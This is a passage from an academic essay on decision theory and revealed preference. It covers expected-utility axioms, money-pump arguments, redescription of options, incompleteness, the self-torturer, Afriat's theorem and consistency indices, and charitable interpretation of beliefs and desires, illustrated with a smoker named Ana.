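- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery matches any lottery in between. If $A \succeq B \succeq C$, there is a probability $p$ such that $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \sim B$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse their order. If $A \succeq B$, then $\{pA, (1-p)C\} \succeq \{pB, (1-p)C\}$ for every $C$ and $p$.

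Her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k),$$

where the lottery $L$ yields outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$. The function is unique up to its scale and zero point, which means that any other function that works equals $a\,u + b$ for some positive number $a$ and some number $b$.

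Suppose Ana prefers stopping to cutting down, and cutting down to carrying on. Suppose also that she is indifferent between cutting down for certain and a treatment that has a three-quarters chance of making her stop and a one-quarter chance of changing nothing. If we give carrying on 0 and stopping 1, then cutting down has to get $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$. If we instead give carrying on 1 and stopping 5, cutting down gets 4, which is still three-quarters of the way from carrying on to stopping. Because the choice of scale is arbitrary, we can't tell from these numbers whether Ana wants to stop more than her brother does.

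In the theorem, the preferences come first, and the utility function represents them. Stopping has the highest number for Ana because she prefers it to her other options. If all she cared about was annoying her doctor, a utility function could represent that equally well. Philosophers disagree about how much the numbers represent, as Wedgwood explains in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* On a formalist reading, the only psychological facts are how a person ranks her options, and the function redescribes that ranking. On a realist reading, the strength of her preferences is a further fact about her mind, which the ranking may reveal. Neither reading makes utility an extra goal alongside the things she wants.

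The theorem also leaves open whether a rational person has to obey the axioms. Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, a person would accept some gamble that might lead to it. Many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, although they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence has a more famous counterexample, which the French economist Allais introduced in the early 1950s. In one version there are 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets win $2,500, 66 win $2,400 and one wins nothing. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets win $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets win $2,500, with every other ticket winning nothing. Many people now go for the $2,500. After we subtract $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides, the first preference implies that

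$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. People who choose this way often say that winning nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for sure.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a candidate with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract $A$). She prefers $A$ to an associate professorship at $5,500 ($B$), and $B$ to an assistant professorship at $6,000 ($C$), because the higher post is more prestigious. But she prefers $C$ to $A$, because it pays a lot more. The dean lets her swap $A$ for $C$, then $C$ for $B$, then $B$ for $A$, and takes a $20 bribe each time. She ends up with the contract she started with and has lost $60.

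A candidate who knew what was coming would see that swapping $C$ for $B$ leads to paying for $A$, which she likes less than $C$, so she would take $C$ and stop. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works on people with foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the meeting. He will first offer to let her keep $A$ for a small fee, an outcome we can call $A^-$. If she refuses, he will offer $B$ in exchange for $A$, and if she refuses again, $C$ in exchange for $A$.

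She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take $C$ because she prefers it to $A$. So the second offer is in effect a choice between $B$ and $C$, and she would take $B$. That makes the first offer a choice between $A^-$ and $B$. If the fee is small enough, she prefers $A^-$, so she pays for a contract that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

This argument is hard to escape, but it isn't a theorem. As the forum post *there are no coherence theorems* emphasises, money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions, whereas mathematicians can prove von Neumann and Morgenstern's result without any. Gustafsson assumes, for instance, that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and that if a combination of preferences would force a person to be irrational in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.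 Someone who will never meet such a dean might doubt the second assumption, but Gustafsson answers that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

### Maurice and the redescription of options

Most instrumentalists who use decision theory are what Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls moderate Humeans. They hold that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, either because a person's preferences about means don't fit her preferences about ends or because her preferences break a rule such as transitivity. An extreme Humean holds that no combination is irrational either. Broome argues that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one.

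His example is a man called Maurice. When the choice is between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. When it is between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome. When it is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering. In symbols, $H \succ R \succ M \succ H$, which is a cycle like the candidate's. But Maurice has an explanation. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So there are really two ways of staying home, $H_M$ and $H_R$, and his preferences are

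$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M,$$

which contains no cycle.

Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but anyone could give one like it. If a person may always include the rejected alternatives in the description of an option, then no option ever turns up in two choices, and her choices can't form a cycle. The defence of Allais's choosers works the same way, by splitting the outcome of winning nothing into two. Transitivity would still stop Maurice from preferring $M$ to $H_R$, for example, but he could never face a choice between those two, because if he can go mountaineering then Rome isn't his only alternative to staying home. Broome calls preferences that could guide a real choice "practical", and he concludes that the moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of practical preferences.

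Money pumps don't help the moderate. The candidate could say that although she prefers $A^-$ to $B$, she prefers $B$ to getting $A^-$ when she could have kept $A$, and so refuse the dean's first offer. Gustafsson blocks this reply by treating outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. Broome considers similar remedies. Rationality might forbid Maurice to count $H_R$ and $H_M$ as different options, or it might let him do so but require him to be indifferent between them. Both remedies imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies.

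James Dreier tried to help the moderate with a thought experiment in which Maurice faces the impossible choice between $H_R$ and $M$. If Maurice would rather have $H_R$, he does care about the difference between the two ways of staying home, and his choices are rational. If he just hadn't noticed the cycle, they are irrational. But Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. Going to Rome makes her homesick if she knows that she could have stayed home. She may well prefer $M$ to $H_R$ and so fail Dreier's test, although her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's.

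Mamou's own reply to Broome is that representing a decision is a separate task from judging it. Anyone who describes a decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can make that claim for the description with three options or for the one with four, but not for both. His preferences are irrational if the three-option description is right, but not if the four-option one is. A moderate Humean is committed only to a view about preferences under a given description, so she can accept limits on redescription without contradicting herself.

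Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, also thinks decision makers should be free to represent their problems as they see fit. He concedes to Broome that consistency can't constrain anyone unless some differences don't matter, but he thinks a person's own values can determine which differences those are. For example, a commitment to treating people impartially stops someone from ranking one outcome above another merely because of who benefits, even if rationality doesn't require that commitment.

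These replies seem to save consistency as a standard that people can apply to themselves. But they depend on a fact about what Maurice cares about, and his three choices don't reveal it because both descriptions fit them. If he started to care about looking cowardly only when somebody pointed out the cycle, there may have been no such fact when he chose. Mamou also grants that an opponent of Hume could revive the argument by claiming that reason limits how a person may describe her options.

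### Thoma's argument about stability

Broome worries that transitivity rules out too little. Thoma asks why an instrumentalist should accept transitivity at all, and argues in *Advice for the Steady* (2017) that the core axioms bind only people who want stable dispositions to choose.

Losing $60 to the dean looks irrational because the candidate wants money. But wanting money is a desire about one feature of an outcome, and the axioms are about preferences between whole outcomes. Thoma argues that if those preferences were the only standard, the money-pump argument would fail. In a cycle there is always something the candidate prefers to what she has, so holding $A^-$ is no special failure by that standard. To explain what is wrong with paying the dean, an instrumentalist has to appeal to her more basic desires. Thoma then asks whether those desires require a consistent ranking, using three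 apartments:

| | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment A | smallest | second best | shortest |
| Apartment B | second largest | best | longest |
| Apartment C | largest | worst | second shortest |

Someone who prefers whichever apartment wins on two features out of three will prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. She could break the cycle by settling on an order, but several orders would fit her desires about equally well, so having a consistent ranking at any one time isn't enough to protect her from losing money. She might rank C first and A last, trade A for B and B for C, then switch to an equally good order with A first and pay to get A back.

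A consistent ranking isn't necessary either. A person with cyclic preferences can keep her money by changing one preference at the right moment, so that she refuses the last trade. A fixed and consistent ranking would serve her if she wanted to be settled, making the same choice between two apartments whenever it came up. Thoma thinks this desire is neither strange nor uncommon, but an instrumentalist can't require anyone to have it. Thoma makes a parallel argument about the independence axiom.

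Gustafsson's candidate keeps the same preferences throughout her meeting with the dean, so the two arguments don't contradict each other directly. Gustafsson and Thoma disagree about a person who has cyclic preferences but escapes by changing them in time. On Gustafsson's view, her preferences were irrational while they were cyclic, because keeping them would have trapped her. On Thoma's view, she did as well by her desires as someone with a consistent ranking would have done. The case for stable preferences is stronger in everyday life, because people don't know which offers are coming and forget what they have turned down. Thoma considers this but sets it aside, since the argument concerns people who know exactly what they will face.

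### Choosing with gaps in one's preferences

Many philosophers reject completeness outright. They think that rationality governs the judgements people make but doesn't oblige them to make a judgement about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing a world where two more people learn to read with one where two more people reach the age of sixty. It is doubtful that a rational person has to rank these. (If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness is nearly automatic, since someone who has to choose will choose something.)

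The small-improvement argument distinguishes indifference between two options from a gap in preferences, where someone neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, compares a career in law with a career as a clarinettist. Suppose a student prefers neither career to the other, and a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't be enough to decide between them. She does prefer the law career with the higher salary to the same career without it. If she were indifferent between the original law career and the clarinet, she would therefore also have to prefer the better-paid law career to the clarinet. She doesn't, so she was never indifferent, and her preferences have a gap.

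This argument isn't conclusive. The student may have a definite ranking that she hasn't discovered, and a small raise wouldn't help her discover it. Or it may be indeterminate what she prefers, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Gustafsson calls incompleteness and indeterminacy the two standard interpretations of such cases.

If the gap is real, it exposes her to a loss. Suppose that she holds $A^+$ and someone offers her $B$ in exchange. She doesn't rank $A^+$ above $B$, so she may accept. Next she may swap $B$ for $A$, because she doesn't rank $B$ above $A$ either. She has gone

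$$A^+ \rightarrow B \rightarrow A, \qquad \text{although } A^+ \succ A.$$

Neither trade went against a preference, but she has ended up with something worse, by her own ranking, than what she started with.

Unlike the dean, the trader can't count on this result, because the student may equally well keep $B$. To turn the case into an argument for completeness, Gustafsson therefore adds the principle that if a person's sequence of choices is irrational but her beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational. Since the student's sequence is irrational and neither choice seems to be, the fault has to lie in her preferences. Tenenbaum would presumably reject this principle, because he thinks someone can be irrational over a long period without being irrational at any moment in it.

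The student could respond by completing her ranking. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. The student could put $B$ above both law careers, below both or in between, and any of these rankings would protect her from the trade. But her present preferences don't favour one of them over another. If she picks one, she may choose her career by a ranking she adopted to avoid an unlikely loss.

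Alternatively, she could keep the gap in her preferences and refuse any option that is worse than one she has already given up. She may still swap $A^+$ for $B$, but she then turns down $A$, so she finishes with $A^+$ or $B$, neither of which is worse than what she started with. The drawback is that what she may choose now depends on her past. Another student with the same preferences and the same offer could swap $B$ for $A$ if she had held $B$ from the start. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen.

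Finally, she could accept the loss. On a view that judges choices only one at a time, she did nothing wrong at either step, and no requirement of rationality applies to the two together. This view is consistent, but it allows her to knowingly give up a higher salary that she wants and get nothing for it.

Refusing options worse than those already given up seems the best of these responses for someone with a real gap in her preferences. She doesn't have to invent a ranking, and she won't give up the raise for nothing. But she needs a good memory, and she has to reject Gustafsson's assumption that the past is irrelevant. There is some support for rejecting it. In response to the common claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms, *there are no coherence theorems* argues that the money pump for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

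### The self-torturer and choosing against a preference

The student's rule never makes her act against a preference, because it applies only to options she hasn't ranked. Someone with cyclic preferences may have to act against one. In a case Warren Quinn published in 1990, a man wears a device that causes pain and has about a thousand settings. Each time he moves up a setting he receives money, and the extra pain is too slight to notice, so he always prefers the next setting to the one he is on. But he would much rather be at the first setting, with no money and no pain, than at the last, where he is rich and in agony. If he acts on his preference for the next setting every time, he ends up at the last one.

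Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) argues that the man's preferences are rationally permissible but that he has to act against one of them. Thoma's *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (2024) explains that Andreou changes the usual standard of instrumental rationality in two ways. People also sort options into rough categories such as terrible, okay, good and great, and Andreou thinks that rational choice must take account of these categories as well as preferences. This alone doesn't help the self-torturer, because the boundaries are vague and no single step takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is merely okay. So Andreou also applies the standard to whole series of choices. Unless something unexpected happens, a person shouldn't end up in a worse category than she could have reached. The man must therefore stop while his situation is still good, even though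 he would prefer to go up one more setting.

Thoma agrees that he should stop but doubts that the categories are needed to explain why. Preferences may be enough once a theory can judge a series of choices. They are not enough under a permissive rule from the 1970s, which allows a person to choose any member of a cycle as long as nothing outside the cycle beats it. The candidate prefers $A$ to $A^-$, $A^-$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, so $A^-$ belongs to such a cycle and the rule would let her pay the dean.

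A stricter rule allows an agent to choose only options that no other option covers. Option $Y$ covers option $X$ if she prefers $Y$ to $X$ and also prefers $Y$ to everything she prefers $X$ to. In the candidate's case, $A$ covers $A^-$, because she prefers $A$ both to $A^-$ and to $B$, the only option she prefers $A^-$ to. Nothing covers $A$, $B$ or $C$, so she may end up with any of them. In the man's case, a setting with a little pain and a fair amount of money should cover the settings that involve agony. If he applies this rule to the whole series, he has to stop before the pain becomes terrible, and at some point this means choosing against a preference.

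Thoma also questions whether preferences between whole options are the final standard. People who face a difficult choice usually start with the reasons for and against each option and form a preference only near the end, so they can make mistakes in forming it. Someone might even come to prefer $A^-$ to $A$, although $A^-$ is the same contract with less money. If her preferences were the final standard, rationality would require her to pay the fee. More plausibly, her preference misrepresents what she wants. Thoma makes the same objection to Andreou's categories, since a person can also be wrong about whether an outcome is good or great by her own standards.

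So an instrumentalist can accept, without criticising anyone's ends, that rationality sometimes requires people to choose against a preference. The self-torturer wants money and wants to avoid pain, and stopping early serves these two desires together better than always acting on his preference between adjacent settings. An instrumentalist who judges each choice separately, and only by the agent's preference at that moment, has to accept that the man is rational to torture himself.

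Neither Andreou's standard nor the stricter rule is likely to identify a single stopping point. Thoma points out in the earlier work that if the man has adopted a ranking on which he should stop at setting 300, he can go on to 301 without harm so long as he stops there. And if he faced a single choice between 300 and 301 on another day, he would have strong reasons to take 301.

Ana may be in a similar position, since no single cigarette does her noticeable harm. If she turns one down, she may be doing so for her health even though she would prefer to smoke it. In that case, a shopkeeper who concluded that she preferred not to smoke it would be mistaken.

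## What consistent choices reveal about preferences

Ana's shopkeeper knows what she buys and what she pays for it. Economists who study demand often know little more about their subjects, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory that would require only this information. Economists of the time explained purchases by utility, which they had no accepted way of measuring. Samuelson wanted to derive the same conclusions about demand from restrictions on choices alone (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). He succeeded only in part, but in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that further restrictions of the same kind yield the rest. Anyone whose purchases obey these restrictions buys just as a person with a utility function would, so economists could calculate utility from purchases, although Samuelson had set out to eliminate it.

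### From the weak axiom to Afriat's theorem

Suppose that on occasion $i$ a buyer faces prices $p_i$ and takes the bundle of goods $x_i$. Another bundle $x_j$ would have cost her $p_i \cdot x_j$ that day. Her choice directly reveals a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$ if she could have afforded $x_j$ instead:

$$p_i \cdot x_j \le p_i \cdot x_i.$$

If $x_j$ would have cost less than $x_i$, the revealed preference is strict, because she could have bought $x_j$ and had money left over. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, if she reveals a preference for $x_i$ over a different bundle $x_j$ on one occasion, she never reveals a preference for $x_j$ over $x_i$ on another.

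A man who buys plums and pears breaks the axiom in two weeks:

| | Price of plums, pears | Plums, pears taken | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Week 2 | 2, 1 | 5, 0 | 10 | 5 |

Each week he pays 10 for the bundle he buys when he could have had the other for 5, so he reveals a strict preference for each over the other. No fixed ranking of bundles in which more fruit is better can explain both purchases. Something else might explain them, though. Perhaps he went off pears between the two weeks, or likes to serve his guests whichever fruit is more expensive. The test assumes that his preferences stay the same and concern only quantities of fruit.

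With two goods, the weak axiom is enough. With three or more, a buyer can satisfy it for every pair of bundles and still go round in a longer circle, as the job candidate did with her three contracts. The generalised axiom rules out circles of every length. Write $x_i \, R \, x_j$ if a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$. The axiom requires that

$$\text{if } x_i \, R \, x_j, \text{ then } p_j \cdot x_i \ge p_j \cdot x_j.$$

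In words, the bundle $x_i$ must not have been cheaper than $x_j$ when she took $x_j$. Unlike the weak axiom, this condition allows indifference, since she may take different bundles on different days if they cost the same.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this kind of consistency is all that utility maximisation requires of a finite list of purchases, and Hal Varian put the condition in its present form in 1982. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state the theorem as the equivalence of three claims:

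- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function gives each chosen bundle at least as high a number as anything else the buyer could have afforded.
- There are numbers $U_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that $U_i \le U_j + \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$ for every $i$ and $j$.
- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.

The numbers in the middle claim have a natural meaning. $U_i$ is the utility of the bundle $x_i$, and $\lambda_j$ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the buyer on occasion $j$. For the man with the fruit, the inequalities are $U_1 \le U_2 - 5\lambda_2$ and $U_2 \le U_1 - 5\lambda_1$. Adding them gives $0 \le -5(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive. When suitable numbers do exist, an economist can build a utility function from them by setting

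$$u(x) = \min_j \big[\, U_j + \lambda_j \, p_j \cdot (x - x_j) \,\big].$$

This function fits the purchases, but the buyer may have a different one. Imagine a second man who always spends his 10 on the cheaper fruit, so he takes 10 plums in the first week and 10 pears in the second. He passes the test. He may care only about the total number of fruits, $x + y$, or he may dislike mixing them and rank bundles by $x^2 + y^2$. Given a choice between 10 plums and 6 of each fruit, he would take the mixture in the first case ($12 > 10$) and the plums in the second ($100 > 72$). But as long as the prices differ, both rankings lead him to spend everything on the cheaper fruit, so no number of these purchases would show which ranking he has. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that computer scientists face the same difficulty when they infer an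 agent's reward function from its behaviour.

### Measuring how far people fall short

The generalised axiom gives only a pass or a fail, and most people who make many choices fail. Economists therefore usually report Afriat's efficiency index as well. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, they count $x_i$ as directly revealed preferred to $x_j$ only if

$$p_i \cdot x_j \le e \, p_i \cdot x_i.$$

Lowering $e$ discards comparisons in which the rejected bundle was nearly as expensive as the chosen one. The index is the highest $e$ at which no violations remain. In the fruit example, the rejected bundle cost 5 and the chosen one 10, so the two strict preferences conflict whenever $10e > 5$. At $e = 0.5$ only a tie is left, so the index is 0.5. One interpretation is that the man wastes up to half his budget through inconsistency.

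An index of 1 doesn't quite guarantee consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which uses such tests to evaluate machine-learning models, points out that the index can equal 1 for choices that violate the axiom if one of the comparisons is an exact tie. Suppose plums and pears both cost 1, and a woman buys 10 plums when 10 pears would have cost the same. Later the price of pears rises to 2, and she pays 20 for 10 pears when 10 plums would still have cost 10. Her choices violate the axiom, but any reduction in $e$ removes the tie and therefore the violation, so her index is still 1.

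In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) calculated the index for 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and, with equal probability, one of its two accounts, and paid €0.25 for every point in it. A cautious person could split the points evenly, and a bolder one could put them all in the account that gave more points. Both could pass the test, which doesn't require any particular attitude to risk.

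The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's violations. Choi and colleagues found lower scores among people with low incomes (by 3.3 percentage points), people with less education (2.6), women (2.4) and older people (5.1). Among households with similar income, education and other characteristics, those whose finances were managed by someone scoring one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. They concluded that the index measures an ability to make good decisions that matters well beyond the experiment.

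More recent work makes that conclusion harder to accept. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 22 similar choices to 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China and compared the results with two years of records of the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases. The average consistency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the two scores were uncorrelated, so a shopper who chose consistently in one setting was no more likely than anyone else to do so in the other.

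The supermarket average is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares among the rounds or months and checked whether the actual order was more consistent than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. The actual order passed this test for 77% of people in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Someone who spends about the same share of her food budget on meat every month will score well in any order, whether or not she responds to prices.

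The scores are not very stable either. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined eight datasets with over 1,600 participants, comparing people's scores on repeated tests or on two halves of the same test. By the standard they used, a reliability below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. The Dutch data had a reliability of 0.503, and several other datasets scored lower. Nitsch and colleagues attribute this mainly to people differing too little from one another, and less to error in measuring each person. Low reliability normally hides correlations rather than creating them, so the link with wealth may well be real. But a difference of a few points on the index is not a good reason to call one person more rational than another.

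### What a consistent chooser may still want

Passing the test can be very easy. Crawford and Tian calculate what share of the possible ways of spending a budget would satisfy the generalised axiom. In their example with two budgets, the share is 82% with two goods and 95% with three. For any fixed number of purchases, it approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, as long as relative prices keep varying. A violation requires a circle of affordable bundles, and somewhere in the circle the buyer must spend mostly on goods that were cheap on another occasion. With hundreds of goods, very few possible bundles are that lopsided. Even if Ana had filled her basket at random, a shop with a full record of her groceries might find no inconsistency.

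A person can also pass the consistency test with strange preferences. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point in the first account in every round would score a perfect 1, as if she cared only about that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever the first was more expensive she was giving up money for nothing. Choi and colleagues treat this as a mistake. To detect such mistakes, they added to each person's 25 choices a mirror image with the two accounts swapped, and the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This seems sensible, but it goes beyond consistency, because it assumes that nobody has a good reason to care which of two equally likely accounts pays out.

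Choices also depend on beliefs. In Hausman's example, Romeo kills himself beside Juliet when he could have waited for her to wake and left with her. His choice doesn't reveal that he preferred death to a life with Juliet, because he thought she was dead. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi would make bad predictions about what he will choose to eat later.

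Even when nobody is mistaken about the facts, different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same choice. Suppose that the money and trouble of taking a course for smokers would reduce Ana's utility by 1 unit, that stopping is worth $V$ units to her, and that she thinks the course will work with probability $p$. She enrols if $pV > 1$. She will refuse if she badly wants to stop but has almost no hope ($V = 10$, $p = 0.05$), and also if she is hopeful but hardly cares ($V = 1$, $p = 0.5$). In both cases $pV$ is 0.5. The clinic could find out $pV$ by varying the price of the course, but not $p$ or $V$ separately.

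Sometimes choices are consistent, but no single set of beliefs fits them. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, describe someone dividing money among three assets, each of which pays in only one of three possible states. She knows that state 2 has a probability of one third, but not how the other two thirds are split between states 1 and 3. She buys more of asset 2 than of asset 1 even though asset 1 is cheaper, which would make sense if she thought state 1 had a probability below one third. When the prices of assets 1 and 3 are swapped, she buys more of asset 2 than of asset 3, as if state 3 had a probability below one third. The two probabilities can't both be below one third, because they add up to two thirds. Yet her choices satisfy the generalised axiom, because at each set of prices she couldn't have afforded the bundle she bought at the other. The most likely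 explanation is that she dislikes unknown odds.

Dembo and colleagues applied increasingly strict tests to 154 people who had faced choices like hers. Only 20 satisfied the generalised axiom exactly. On a version of the index that allows for dislike of unknown odds, 68.2% scored above 0.9. Only 28.6% did on a version that required them to maximise expected utility and treat the three states as equally likely.

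Manners and duties cause a different problem. Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes one if there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing if only one is left, because it would be rude to take the last. So she rejects an apple in favour of nothing, but accepts that same apple when there is a second one. This violates the weak axiom, applied to menus, though there is nothing wrong with how she chooses. (Treating "the last apple" as a separate option would remove the violation, just as a finer description of staying at home removed Maurice's cycle.) If she only ever saw bowls with one apple, her choices would satisfy the axiom, but her host might wrongly conclude that she didn't like apples.

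Sen thought that people who act from duty sometimes choose what they expect to be worse for themselves. Hausman would probably say the guest does prefer to leave the last apple, since he uses "preference" for a ranking that takes everything into account, including politeness. The disagreement is partly about the word "preference". But a host who wants to please the guest needs to know that she would enjoy the apple, and Hausman's total ranking doesn't show that separately.

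An economist might try to improve the evidence by counting a preference as revealed only when a person's choices and words agree. Buchak (2009), a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his objection to this proposal. When a person's choices and words disagree, as Ana's do every morning, she has to decide which to endorse. To decide that, she would need a considered preference about which to endorse, so the problem starts again.

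### Thoma's defence

Many philosophers conclude from cases like Romeo's that preferences can't be patterns of choice. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, thinks these cases show instead that economists need to know what people believe, but only to describe their options properly. On Thoma's proposal, the description has to fit the person's beliefs about her options and include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present. Described this way, Romeo's options were death and life without Juliet, and his choice of death reveals a preference he really had. Similarly, the guest's choice reveals that she prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. Preferences can then still be patterns of choice, and economists needn't take a position on what goes on in people's heads when they choose.

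Thoma (2021) has another reason for resisting the view that economists' preferences are mental states. Suppose a woman usually drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but has tea before important meetings to keep calm. To represent her choices by a single ranking, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". Thoma doubts that people form such detailed attitudes. On a quiet day, the woman just thinks she likes coffee.

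Beck replies that a mental state doesn't have to be conscious. The woman's preference could be whatever mechanism leads her to coffee on some days and tea on others. If an economist has observed her only on quiet days, the ranking "coffee above tea" fits every choice observed so far but misdescribes the mechanism, and it will predict the wrong drink when she has a meeting. Beck also argues that Thoma's account of options still relies on motives. If a feature changes someone's choice, the obvious explanation is that she cares about it, so an economist who lists the features that matter is already using information about her preferences.

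This last objection seems to me too quick if Thoma's aim is only to predict choices.

An economist who watches the woman on days with and without meetings can discover that meetings change what she drinks, without explaining why. Beliefs are a bigger difficulty, because Thoma's method starts from what Romeo believed, which somebody has to work out from what he said and did.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

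Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that economists should treat beliefs and preferences as real even though they can't observe them directly, much as physicists treat electrons. But each choice depends on both beliefs and preferences. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed how an observer could separate them. The observer first finds an event that a person doesn't care about in itself, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose she prefers $20 to $10, but doesn't mind which amount she gets on heads and which on tails. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely. If she is also indifferent between $9 for certain and a coin toss for $20 or nothing, the utility of $9 is halfway between the utilities of $20 and nothing. If she is then indifferent between the $9 and a ticket that pays $20 if it rains and nothing otherwise, she gives rain a probability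 of one half.

Ramsey's method assumes that Ana maximises expected utility, which few of the people Dembo and colleagues studied came close to doing. It is also hard to apply to her smoking. An observer could offer her a bet on whether she will stop, but she cares about stopping for its own sake, and the bet would give her a new reason to stop.

Donald Davidson, who ran experiments on choice in the 1950s, extended the problem to speech. Ana's remark that she wants to stop is evidence only if the listener knows what she means, and he can't know that without some idea of what she believes and wants. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which tells us to interpret people as largely consistent and as largely right about the world by our own standards. The principle allows for particular errors and for weakness of will. But Davidson held that charity is not optional, because if a creature's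 behaviour formed no coherent pattern, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs or desires at all.

In 1974, David Lewis asked how an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis asked the interpreter to give Karl beliefs and desires that make sense of his behaviour, and that the interpreter could imagine having after a life like Karl's. This second requirement is a form of charity that applies to ends as well as beliefs. For example, a desire for a long life might fit everything a man ever does, but so might a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case for one lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis later explained that charity favours crediting the man with the first as a basic desire.

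Whether a charitable interpreter discovers people's preferences or assumes them depends on whether he is relying on the assumption that they are consistent or the assumption that they want reasonable things. The first can be partly tested, since people can fail the generalised axiom and many do. An interpreter can always explain a failure away by supposing that the person slipped, changed her mind or saw the options differently, but the more often he has to do this, the less reason he has to credit her with a stable ranking. The second assumption is much harder to test by watching people choose. Choi and colleagues relied on it when they counted loyalty to one account as a mistake, and the choices alone could not have shown that judgement to be wrong.

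An instrumentalist says that no end is irrational in itself, but she may have to use a standard of which ends are reasonable to find out what someone's ends are. For example, Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays, and a charitable interpreter would look hard for another explanation of his behaviour. The instrumentalist can answer that her standard is only a generalisation about what people tend to want, like a doctor's expectation that a patient with a cough has a cold, and that she isn't criticising anyone who is different. That seems right, but a doctor can check a diagnosis with a laboratory test, whereas the evidence for what people tend to want comes from earlier interpretations that also relied on charity.

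Davidson and Lewis would resist the idea that there must be a hidden fact for charity to get right or wrong. On their view, to have a preference is largely to be best interpreted as having it. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit equally well, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison works for utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point, but not for Ana. An interpreter who gives most weight to making sense of what she does will say that she prefers to smoke. One who gives more weight to what she says, and to the presumption that people want long lives, will say that she prefers to stop and keeps failing. Neither Davidson nor Lewis gives a rule for weighing these considerations, and computer scientists have since proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell an agent's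 goals from its mistakes.

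## Experiments in which people's preferences change with the question

When Ana buys fewer cigarettes one week, her shopkeeper can't be sure why, because prices, her mood and her plans may all have changed. An experimenter, however, can keep the options the same and change only the question. If the answers differ systematically, the options can't be the reason. Standard economic theory predicts that they won't differ, because it treats every way of asking as a measurement of the same preference ranking.

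### Choosing a bet and pricing it

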